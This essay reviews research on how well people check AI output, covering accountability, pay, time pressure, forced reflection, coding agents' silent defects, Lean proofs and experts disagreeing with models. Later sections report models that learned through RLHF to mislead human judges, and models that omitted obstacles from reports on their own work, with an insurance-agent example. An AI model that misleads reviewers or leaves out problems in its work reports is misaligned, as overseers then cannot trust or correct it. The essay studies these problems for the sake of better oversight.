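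People describe their own checking as a trade-off. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry or the AI had done well before. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Some had decided not to check and knew it was a risk. Others realised only afterwards that they had not checked, for instance when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist. A trade-off can describe a deliberate decision to skip a check, but it poorly describes people who did not realise they had stopped checking.

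### Unknown error rates, clusters and lost skill

A reviewer who wants to apply the rule needs to know *p*, and can learn it only by checking. Lijo calculates how much checking is needed to justify stopping. In his example, where checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of 0.85%, an organisation needs 352 audited drafts in a row without an error before it can be 95% confident that the rate is low enough. The insurance office would need about 1,000 if it counted its customers' losses. The audits must be thorough enough to find any error, and the reviewer's six-minute check is not. The count also applies only to one kind of work, and a new version of the AI may have a different error rate, which the office would have no way to notice once it stopped checking.

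Underestimating the AI's error rate, *p*, wastes more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes on each draft but causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. (This applies when more than about 8.5% of drafts are wrong.) A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times less reliable than it is wastes only about seven minutes. Uncertainty about *p* is therefore a reason to check more than the best guess would suggest. Lijo has tested overtrust on AI reviewers but not on people. The AI reviewers checked far less and missed more errors when he understated the error rate.

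An average error rate can also hide where the errors are. Suppose that both of the day's wrong letters are among 20 about flood damage, and the other 180 are all correct. The average is still 1%, which suggests the firm should check nothing. But one flood letter in ten is wrong, so checking each of them is worth $20 to the firm and costs $3. The firm should therefore read the flood letters and skip the rest. Reviewers may instead check least where errors are most common. Huang and his co-authors cite research in which people relied more on AI for harder and less predictable tasks, even where it was less accurate, and other research in which people checked less carefully as tasks became more complex.

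Errors that share a cause are also worth more to find. If the software has misread a clause and will repeat the mistake in the next 50 letters, a reviewer who catches the first error can prevent the rest. That check avoids losses on 51 letters, so a reviewer who considers only the current letter will check too little.

The rule also treats each decision as separate, although skipping checks makes later ones less effective. Bainbridge noted that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop it only by using it and seeing how well it worked. One of the people Dissanayake interviewed said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." In the insurance office, a check that reveals half the errors is worth $10 when customers' losses count. If the reviewer skips so many checks that their knowledge fades and a check reveals only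 one error in ten, it is worth $2, which is less than it costs, so the rule now favors skipping it.

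## Does careful checking return when people have time and must answer for the result?

An experimenter can change people's pay, time or accountability while keeping the machine and its errors the same. These changes should help a lot if people miss errors because they have no time or reason to look, but only a little if they miss them because their attention is limited. People may also be unable to judge the output, in which case neither money nor time will help.

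Attention and incentives are hard to separate, because people with limited attention still have some choice about where to direct it. An incentive might shift attention between tasks without increasing the total, in which case checking would improve only if the incentive was for checking. Experimenters therefore need to vary both whether people are held accountable and what they are held accountable for.

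### Accountable for accuracy or for speed

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the effects of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. They gave 181 people who were not pilots a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They held four groups accountable for different things: the accuracy of their responses, their overall performance, their speed, or how well they followed a moving target. They told a comparison group that nobody would record its performance.

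People accountable for accuracy or overall performance checked the aid's advice more and made fewer errors, but those accountable for speed or for following the target did not improve.

This is strong evidence that incentives affect how carefully people check, because the groups differed in what they expected to answer for, not in their ability to pay attention. It also shows that people can be held accountable for the wrong thing. For example, an insurer that reprimands reviewers who haven't cleared the day's letters by four o'clock holds them accountable only for speed.

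The benefit would probably be smaller at work, because the comparison group was told that nobody would record what they did. Few employees are told this, and people who are may try less hard than usual. But the groups accountable for speed and target-following expected someone to look at their results and did no better, so being watched was evidently not enough to make people check.

The students in Skitka's NASA experiment also had little to gain from checking well, since they took part to fulfil a course requirement.

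Two other experiments found that accountability helped. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested accountability on two kinds of participants and linked the improvement to people who saw themselves as accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. If the four groups were equal, each had only 13 students, so a few careless people could have changed the result. An aid that is wrong four times in ten also gives people much more practice at catching errors than a system that drafts 99 good letters in 100.

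### Pilots who already felt responsible

By contrast, making professional airline pilots formally accountable did not significantly change their performance in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

Pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, and on a real flight they risk their own lives as well as their passengers'. An experimenter who asks them to justify their decisions may add little to that. If so, the result shows that these pilots already had plenty of accountability, not that accountability is useless. However, this explanation also supports the attentional view, because it implies that the pilots' errors are the ones that remain when people are already strongly motivated.

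The finding that pilots who felt accountable checked more is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers looked for it after the experiment and had not assigned anyone to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more responsible. If so, making pilots feel accountable would not make them check more, and an airline might do better to select conscientious pilots.

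When Mosier's pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they also tended to remember cues that had never appeared. Some recalled the signs they would have expected if the machine had been right. A threat of punishment is unlikely to make people check again if they sincerely remember seeing the evidence. It might make them look more carefully the first time, but only if they know they are prone to this mistake.

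### Warnings and statements of responsibility

Many employers tell staff that they remain responsible for any AI output they use. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested such a statement in a hiring task, where participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some received general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and some were reminded that the decision was their responsibility. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports a sample of 93 people.

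The warning about errors led people to verify more, while the statement of responsibility did not. Learning that the system makes mistakes gives people a new reason to look for them, but most people choosing an applicant already know that the choice is theirs. The participants also faced no consequences if they chose badly, so the experiment tested a reminder of responsibility rather than responsibility itself. With about 31 people for each message, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

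People who verified more also chose more suitable applicants, but Kupfer and colleagues report this as a correlation. Those who opened more of the dashboard may have been better judges of applicants anyway.

The experiment also varied how much the dashboard condensed each applicant's data. People who saw highly condensed data spent less time on the part of the dashboard that displayed it. Kupfer and colleagues recommend condensing the data less to reduce automation bias. But the shorter time is weak evidence of poor checking, since condensed data takes less time to read.

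Whom people answer to also matters. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, point out that accountable people often work harder and decide better, but may also try to guess what the person judging them would like. If an insurer's manager has just bought an expensive AI system and cares mostly about whether it looks like a success, reviewers might find it safer to approve its mistakes than to hold up its work. Making them more accountable to that manager could then lead to less checking.

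In a thesis, Wilkins found surprisingly little research on how accountability affects people who work with automation. Researchers have more often tested the effect of money.

### What money changes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) asked 114 online volunteers to find the exit from difficult mazes while seeing an AI's suggestion. Each person earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents.

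The researchers also highlighted the AI's proposed path on the maze for half the volunteers, who could then see where it went through a wall. On the same statistical scale, the highlighted path reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 2.47 and the larger bonus reduced it by 0.93. Making the check easier therefore had a larger effect than multiplying the reward by 50. This fits the economic view that the effort of checking matters as much as the benefit, and it gives employers a reason to spend money on better displays before bonuses.

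In a much larger experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that offering a bonus did not make people more accurate. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was right. Half of the workers could win an extra 75 pence by finishing in the most accurate tenth.

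The bonus was small. The workers earned £1.95 for the task, and someone with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence more. They may also have been trying hard already. They caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise, and a bonus would not give them that understanding. *Human-AI Complementarity* likewise reported no significant gain from a bonus for accuracy.

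Beck and colleagues also varied the effort of objecting. Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures. They accepted more of the AI's errors but also made fewer false objections, so their overall accuracy did not fall. In signal detection terms, the extra typing raised their threshold for objecting without making them worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones. The effect was small, but the extra work was only a few keystrokes. A reviewer who has to write a paragraph to justify each rejection, but nothing to justify an approval, has a stronger reason to approve.

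### When the AI is wrong and silence is free

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports that people lost money by following AI advice they were free to ignore. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always answer "I don't know". The researchers chose details that rarely appear in text online and used a language model that got nearly all of them wrong.

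In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. One of these experiments, with 843 people, reminded them of the stakes before every question:

| Condition | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
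| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

Having money at stake made people consult the AI less (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3) and answer correctly more often. But about three-quarters of their answers were still wrong, so they lost roughly six cents a question, which they could have avoided by saying "I don't know" every time.

The participants may still have cared about the money. In another experiment, with nothing at stake, people with access to the AI reported far more confidence in their answers than people without it (75.9 against 29.6 on average). Someone who believes an answer is probably right should bet on it, even if the belief is mistaken. The incentive gave people a reason to be careful but no information about how bad the AI was. They also had little except memory to check it against, so the experiment with the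 incentive measures how willing people are to withhold an answer more than how well they check one.

Reminding people about the payments seems to have mattered. When the researchers explained the payments only at the start, people with the AI said "I don't know" about as rarely as people with no money at stake. With a reminder before each question, the share rose from 2% to 8%. The experiments differed in other ways too, since only the first asked people how confident they were. Still, the result suggests that an employer should not expect much from a policy that staff read once on their first day.

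Showing people the AI's answer automatically had much the same effect as letting them ask for it. The last experiment, with 853 participants, did this for everyone assigned to the AI. With nothing at stake, 1% of their responses were "I don't know", compared with 35% among participants who saw no AI answer. With money at stake, the figures were 7% and 39%. A reviewer who is given a finished draft also sees the AI's answer without asking for it.

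### Pay combined with feedback

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 450 online participants reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Participants could use a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give wrong answers to some of the puzzles. About half the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also found out immediately whether each answer was right, which Marcoccia's participants did not.

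Among people who opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer, 42.3% of those with pay and feedback rejected it, compared with 20.0% of the others. Those with pay and feedback also accepted correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not just become suspicious of everything. This is one of the largest improvements in any of these experiments, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that people cannot help deferring to a machine.

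Still, people who had money at stake and had just seen the chatbot fail accepted most of its wrong answers. The participants also each solved one puzzle without the chatbot, which allows a rough comparison with their unaided ability:

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Difference | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

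Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, but did not reduce how far they fell below what they could do alone when the chatbot was wrong. Some of the extra rejections may therefore have come from people who were thinking harder about the puzzle and happened to notice that the chatbot's answer differed from their own.

Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so nobody can tell which one caused the effect. This matters to employers because a firm can start paying for accuracy right away, but it can give immediate feedback only on errors it already knows about, such as ones it planted.

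### Thirty seconds, or as long as they like

Shaw and Nave also tested the effect of time pressure in an experiment with 485 people, some from a university laboratory and the rest recruited online. One group had 30 seconds per puzzle and the other had as long as it wanted. Without the chatbot, people with unlimited time got 46.9% of puzzles right, and the time limit reduced that to 32.6%.

People with unlimited time solved more puzzles but were no more likely to overrule the chatbot when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 74.6% of the time without a time limit and 72.3% of the time with one. This suggests that haste was not the main reason people followed bad advice.

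Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers had no time limit, and they spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or wrongly. After the researchers allowed for age, attitudes to AI and other differences, the slowest workers were somewhat more accurate. But slow workers may simply be careful people, so this does not show that more time would help a hasty worker.

Neither experiment fairly tests the organisational view. Even with unlimited time, a crowdworker on a fixed fee halves their hourly pay by taking twice as long over a task, while a salaried reviewer with fewer letters has no such reason to hurry. Having thirty seconds for a single puzzle is also very different from reviewing 200 letters a day, where fully checking one letter leaves less time for the next. The results show that people don't automatically use spare time to question a machine, but they leave open whether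 an overloaded reviewer would catch more errors with half the work.

### Letting people see the machine fail

Besides giving people feedback after they make a mistake, trainers can let them experience the machine's failures in advance. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people supervised a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered occasional wrong diagnoses during training later looked up more of the information they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses than those whose training included no failures.

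The researchers recorded what people looked up and compared it with what full verification required. Moray had found that earlier research lacked such a standard. With it, the researchers could show that someone had checked too little even when no error got through. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who checked least, although some who checked too little made no mistake.

Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias needs qualifying, because experiencing failures can increase checking, at least for a while. However, the study had only 24 participants, and nobody followed them for months to see whether a long run of correct diagnoses undid the training.

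Early failures don't always make people check more. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, expecting the errors to make people more suspicious. The errors made no difference to how well people judged the next seven figures. Some workers may have overlooked the early errors, and others may have blamed difficult tables. Bahner's trainees and Shaw and Nave's participants had more reason to revise their opinion of the machine. This suggests that only unmistakable failures make people check more, though no experiment has tested this directly.

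### Answering before the machine does

Designers can also try to force people to think. *Cognitive forcing* interrupts a person's quick acceptance of an answer, for example by making them commit to their own before they see the machine's. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

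In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

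When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three forcing conditions, which did not differ significantly from one another. Forcing raised the share who found the correct ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing closed less than half of the gap.

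Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. People did better when the AI was wrong, but the averages imply that their accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%, though this could be chance. If the drop is real, forcing improves accuracy in this task only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. An office whose software makes one mistake in 100 letters would then lose both accuracy and time by using forcing, which would be worthwhile only if a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction.

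The benefit does not always appear. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They were especially ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need the most help. Forcing makes people spend time or give an answer, but they can still answer carelessly and then switch to the machine's answer.

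### An experiment in a working office

Neither prediction holds in its strict form. Checking improves when people are held accountable for accuracy, are paid for each correct answer or see the machine fail, so a fixed human limit cannot be the whole explanation. But it rarely improves enough for people to catch most errors, and extra time alone did not make them more willing to reject wrong answers. A general reminder of responsibility and a small chance of a bonus had no measurable effect.

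Most participants were students or online workers, and most had no more than a few dollars to lose. Their sessions were also short, about 15 minutes in *To Trust or to Think*. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied how much time 393 people had and when they could use a language model, but even its longer version lasted only about 40 minutes. Complacency at work and the habits that prevent it may take months to develop.

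To settle the dispute, researchers would have to vary workload, pay and accountability in one months-long study of professionals. In the insurance office, they could give every reviewer 80 letters a day. Half the reviewers would have the whole day, enough to spend six minutes on each letter. The other half would have three hours and spend the rest of the day on the telephone. Within each half, reviewers would earn a bonus for accuracy, have to explain their missed errors to a manager, both, or neither. The researchers would plant errors in the letters and count how many each reviewer caught.

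Suppose an experiment gives 160 reviewers 60 planted errors each over six months, and their catch rates vary by about 20 percentage points around the average. It would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of about nine points from any one change. To show as reliably that a bonus works better when people have time, the bonus's effect would have to be about 19 points larger with extra time than without it, or the experiment would need many more reviewers. That may explain why researchers usually change one thing at a time.

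But changing only reviewers' time or only their stake in the result can give the wrong answer. Reviewers with three hours can properly check only 30 of their 80 letters, however much they earn. A researcher who offered a bonus only to these reviewers might find a small effect and blame human nature, even though they lacked the time to check more letters. Another who gave extra time only to reviewers with no stake in the result might find that they spent it on something else, and conclude that workload doesn't matter.

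The three explanations predict different results for the reviewers who have the whole day, a good bonus and a manager to answer to. If incentives are the main cause, these reviewers should still catch most planted errors in the sixth month. If the main cause is fading attention, they should start well and miss more errors as the weeks of correct letters go by. If it is a lack of knowledge, they should catch planted misspelt surnames but approve planted misapplied exclusions from the first day.

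## Can reviewers find the errors when they do look?

An insurance reviewer with plenty of time and a good bonus may still approve a misapplied exclusion, because recognising one takes some knowledge of insurance law. An experiment that records only whether people accepted a wrong answer cannot distinguish this reviewer from one who never looked. Programming is easier to study, because researchers can plant a defect in code and log every test the reviewer runs.

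### Thirty-six programmers and a silent defect

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their 12 interviews with an experiment of this kind. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, which wrote code directly into their file. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two it passed the check but contained a silent defect, a mistake the check did not cover. The instructions warned participants that the check tested only basic functions. Participants moved on when the check passed and they were satisfied with the code.

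One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

People readily spotted the faults that the automatic check exposed, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. In 34 of the other 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

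The logs show where each failed attempt stopped:

| How far the person got | Silent defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory automatic check | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not one connected with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

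In 34 of these cases, people rubber-stamped the code, approving it without any check that could have revealed the defect. Yet in 28 of the 34, they had done more than the task required, and a manager watching them would have seen them checking. Only the other six fit the usual picture of a person who clicks "approve" and moves on.

It is harder to say why so many stopped at a general check, because the table groups them together whatever their reason. Some may have been saving effort, since a general check is the easiest kind to make. One said afterwards that the tasks "felt low stakes". Another blamed a lack of knowledge: "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation."

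More skilled programmers did better. Beginners dealt with 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers with 39% and advanced programmers with 57%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, with two silent defects each, so one more success by a beginner would have raised the beginners' figure by about eight points. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The defect mattered at least as much as the programmer, since success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task. The overall rate of 39% is therefore specific to these six defects and is not a general rate for programmers.

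The earlier interviews suggest how a general check becomes a habit. People mentioned low stakes, hurry and past success, and also said they judged an agent by its visible result. One asked for a feature, tried a few functions and carried on without reading the code. Another described long exchanges in which the user sent replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". An employer who counts messages or clicks would rate such an exchange as close supervision.

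### What the extra five minutes prove

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they did not. Some of the extra time was a result of finding the defect, because the times cover the whole task and only people who found a defect had to repair it and test the repair. The difference therefore doesn't show that reviewers would find more errors if they slowed down.

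In the keyboard records, people were not typing for an average of 62% of the time on the successful tasks and 43% on the others. Multiplying these shares by the average times gives roughly 6.7 and 2.5 minutes without typing, so most of the additional time was not spent typing. People may have been reading and thinking, or waiting for the agent to rewrite the code.

A cleaner comparison comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions but didn't have to repair anything. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Programmers who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted it took 97. Rejecting took about a quarter longer, compared with nearly twice as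 long in the coding tasks. Some of those 26 extra seconds probably came after the programmer had become suspicious. In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked, and those who suspected a fault often worked through an example to confirm it.

When the assertion was correct, right and wrong judgements took about the same time (103 and 108 seconds), so slow judgements were not more accurate in general. Neither study assigned people different amounts of time. Shaw and Nave did, and found that people with unlimited time were no more likely to overrule a chatbot that was wrong.

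After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed all participants how their code had performed. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. About 92% did some extra checking in both rounds, but recognition of the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Their checks also seem to have been better targeted in the second round, although that difference could be chance. Practice with the interface may explain some of the improvement.

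So in the first round people lacked both knowledge of Python and a reason to suspect any particular part of the code. "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions," one said of the feedback. Expecting a trap was useful in an experiment where a third of the tasks contained a hidden defect, but a programmer whose agent is right 99 times in 100 will seldom learn to expect one. The participants' confidence hardly changed (from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5).

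The suspicion may also fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people, so this evidence is weak.

### What makes a wrong answer hard to see

Kaufman and Murali found that programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the wrong ones as wrong. They were about equally confident in both cases, around 4 out of 5. One function returned the items that two lists share, listing each item once. The wrong assertion for it looked sensible, but it required the answer to contain 1 twice if the first list did. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed a fault.

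One explanation is that people tend to accept whatever an AI offers. Signal detection theory can separate that tendency, measured by c, from an inability to tell right from wrong, measured by d′. Overall, the programmers rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, compared with 2.3 for the two insurance reviewers in the earlier example, and a c of about 0.3, which indicates a mild reluctance to object. Removing that reluctance would barely help, because with the same d′ and no bias they would judge about 62% of each kind correctly, and they already averaged 61%.

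A reviewer with this ability and threshold who read 200 letters, two of them wrong, would catch one wrong letter and delay about 52 good ones. The programmers received a $12 gift card for 45 to 60 minutes' work, so people with more at stake might do better. Still, the figures suggest that the problem was difficulty in judging more than unwillingness to object.

Neither years of programming nor experience writing assertions predicted who would judge well. In the silent-defect experiment, by contrast, advanced programmers did better than beginners, but people there could run the code on their own inputs, which gave a skilled programmer more ways to expose a fault than reading alone.

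Adding AI explanations did not help reviewers overall. Kaufman and Murali put a plain-language comment on most of the assertions, and even comments that described the assertion exactly brought no overall improvement. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, people judged 54% of cases correctly, against 63% with no comment. That gap could be chance, but people were also significantly more confident. The assertions and comments came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Newer models would write fewer bad assertions and comments, but nothing suggests that people have become better at spotting those that remain.

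Explanations sometimes help. In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos et al., a highlighted path let people check the AI's answer at a glance. But a comment on a line of code gives readers something else to compare with the code, and people took longer when comments were included.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to draft reviews of scientific literature, which stops at three points until the researcher approves its work. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of 63 users reported high trust in its summaries without further human checking. Those who expected it to save them time tended to trust it more. The survey measured attitudes and did not test whether anyone had missed an error, so it is weak evidence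 of careless review. But it suggests that requiring approval doesn't persuade everyone that they need to check.

Training on people's approval can also make a model more persuasive, as Mitchell and colleagues fear. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn higher ratings from people. The training made people approve more wrong answers, with increases of 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems, but did not make the models better at the tasks.

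Those models are obsolete, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones. More recent work found a related problem in agents' reports on their own work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) discloses that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor had. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models otherwise performed much like their predecessor on most alignment tests, according to the company's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

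Even an expert can't detect this kind of omission by reading the output alone. Suppose the insurance agent cannot open a customer's policy, so it drafts the refusal from a standard template and doesn't disclose this. A lawyer could study the letter for an hour and find it sound. The reviewer would have to check the log of the agent's actions, which can be enormous for a complex agent. Mitchell and colleagues list what there is to log, including the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools, the inputs it sends them, its changes of plan and its messages to other programs, some of which disappear before anyone can read them.

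### Tests, citations and AI critics

Reviewers do better when they can rely on evidence that doesn't depend on how the work reads. The simplest example is a test, which runs the program on a known input and compares the result with the right one. But a test covers only what its writer thought of. One participant in the silent-defect experiment noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the task required the code to treat them alike. The participant reported, "When I tested that requirement myself, it failed." Another had the same kind of test available but didn't ask what it left out, and assumed the code was correct when the supplied tests passed.

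Citations also help by showing the reviewer where to look. If the insurance letter links to the clause it relies on, the reviewer can check in seconds whether the clause exists. Deciding whether it applies to this customer's burst pipe still requires someone who knows the law. Users of the literature system asked for clearer links between its claims and its sources, which would speed up checking whether a source exists more than judging whether it applies.

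Reviewers can also hand the checking to an AI critic, a model that looks for faults in another model's output. Several of the 36 programmers tried the simplest version of this by asking the agent that had written the code to check it or write tests for it. If the agent got a requirement wrong, its tests may well contain the same mistake. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that the value of such tests depends on whether the user understands what they covered.

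A critic adds less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose it catches 80% of the errors it doesn't share. Out of 100 wrong letters, it would catch 80 if it shared none of the errors, but only 48 if it would misread the policy in the same way in 40 of them. A critic built on a different model, or one that can consult the policy database when the writer could not, should share fewer of the writer's mistakes.

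If a critic flags ten of the day's 200 letters and the reviewer reads only those, the reviewer has 48 minutes for each instead of less than three, but depends entirely on the critic for the other 190. Mitchell and colleagues warn that when separate models plan, carry out and evaluate the work, important information can be lost before a person sees it.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics has a much stronger tool than tests, which try one case at a time. In a formal language such as Lean, a mathematician writes out a theorem and its proof in full, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps and the accepted axioms. A proof the kernel accepts covers every case the theorem describes, and nobody needs to trust its author.

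This lets people collaborate with strangers as well as machines. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project to formalise the prime number theorem, which concerns how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The organisers published a map of all the statements they needed, and software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend volunteered to prove them one at a time. AI can now do the whole job. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), a program from the company Axiom translates a researcher's problem from ordinary language into Lean and writes a proof, and a separate checker verifies each step.

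On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That leaves roughly 400 manuscripts for people to check by reading. A mathematician who checked one every working day, which is quick for a careful referee, would need about 80 weeks. The three withdrawals are a poor guide to how many other errors there are, because they include only what was found within a day.

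If a plus turns into a minus halfway through a proof, so that a step no longer follows, Lean's kernel rejects the proof. But the kernel can't detect a wrong sign in the theorem's statement, so it will accept a correct proof of a theorem nobody meant to prove.

The mismatch can be worse than a wrong sign. Suppose a theorem should cover every whole number above 5, but a slip in the formal version adds the condition that the number is also below 3. No number meets both conditions, so any claim about such numbers is vacuously true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, described the gap as the question "did I write down the right thing?" *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the Italian company noze's account of an earlier set of OpenAI proofs, likewise concludes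 that a person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the question that matters.

Outside mathematics, the right statement to prove is often harder to find. The insurance office wants software that refuses a claim only when an exclusion in the customer's policy applies. A programmer might write this as "every refusal cites an exclusion", and a proof checker could confirm that the software always obeys that rule. But the letter that cites an exclusion missing from the customer's policy would satisfy it too.

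A formal statement is much shorter than its proof. The ten results that noze discusses ran to 249 pages. But people can misjudge short statements too. The assertions that Python programmers misjudged half the time were only a line or two long. Mathematicians reading definitions in their own field should do considerably better than programmers filling in a survey. Many experts will examine the formal version of a famous problem, but a minor result among several hundred may get one reader or none.

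### When the reviewer is wrong

When a reviewer disagrees with an AI, the reviewer may be the one who is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer that a solver could not guess. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 without human hints.

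The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts corrected these, it was clear that Astra had been right in every case.

The researchers re-examined these problems because the AI and the expert disagreed. If both had made the same mistake, they would have agreed, and nobody would have had reason to look again. A shared mistake is unlikely when the answer is hard to guess, though some of the experts had used AI tools on their own problems. Published test sets have similar faults. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics? (2026)*, experts audited cases in which models had apparently failed, and errors in the test material accounted for 63% of them.

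People's objections can still be useful when the AI is more often right. Suppose a physicist gets 90% of problems of some kind right and the AI gets 98%, their mistakes are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. When they disagree, the AI is right about 83% of the time. But the disagreement raises the chance that the AI is wrong from 2% to about 17%, so this problem is much more worth checking than one on which they agree. The physicist should check both answers.

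A second AI can also raise objections, but the same caution applies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 problems, all of them among the 49 that Astra solved. A physicist who used Opus to check Astra would have found three problems on which Astra was right and Opus gave a wrong answer or none. Opus also failed to solve the only problem that Astra got wrong.

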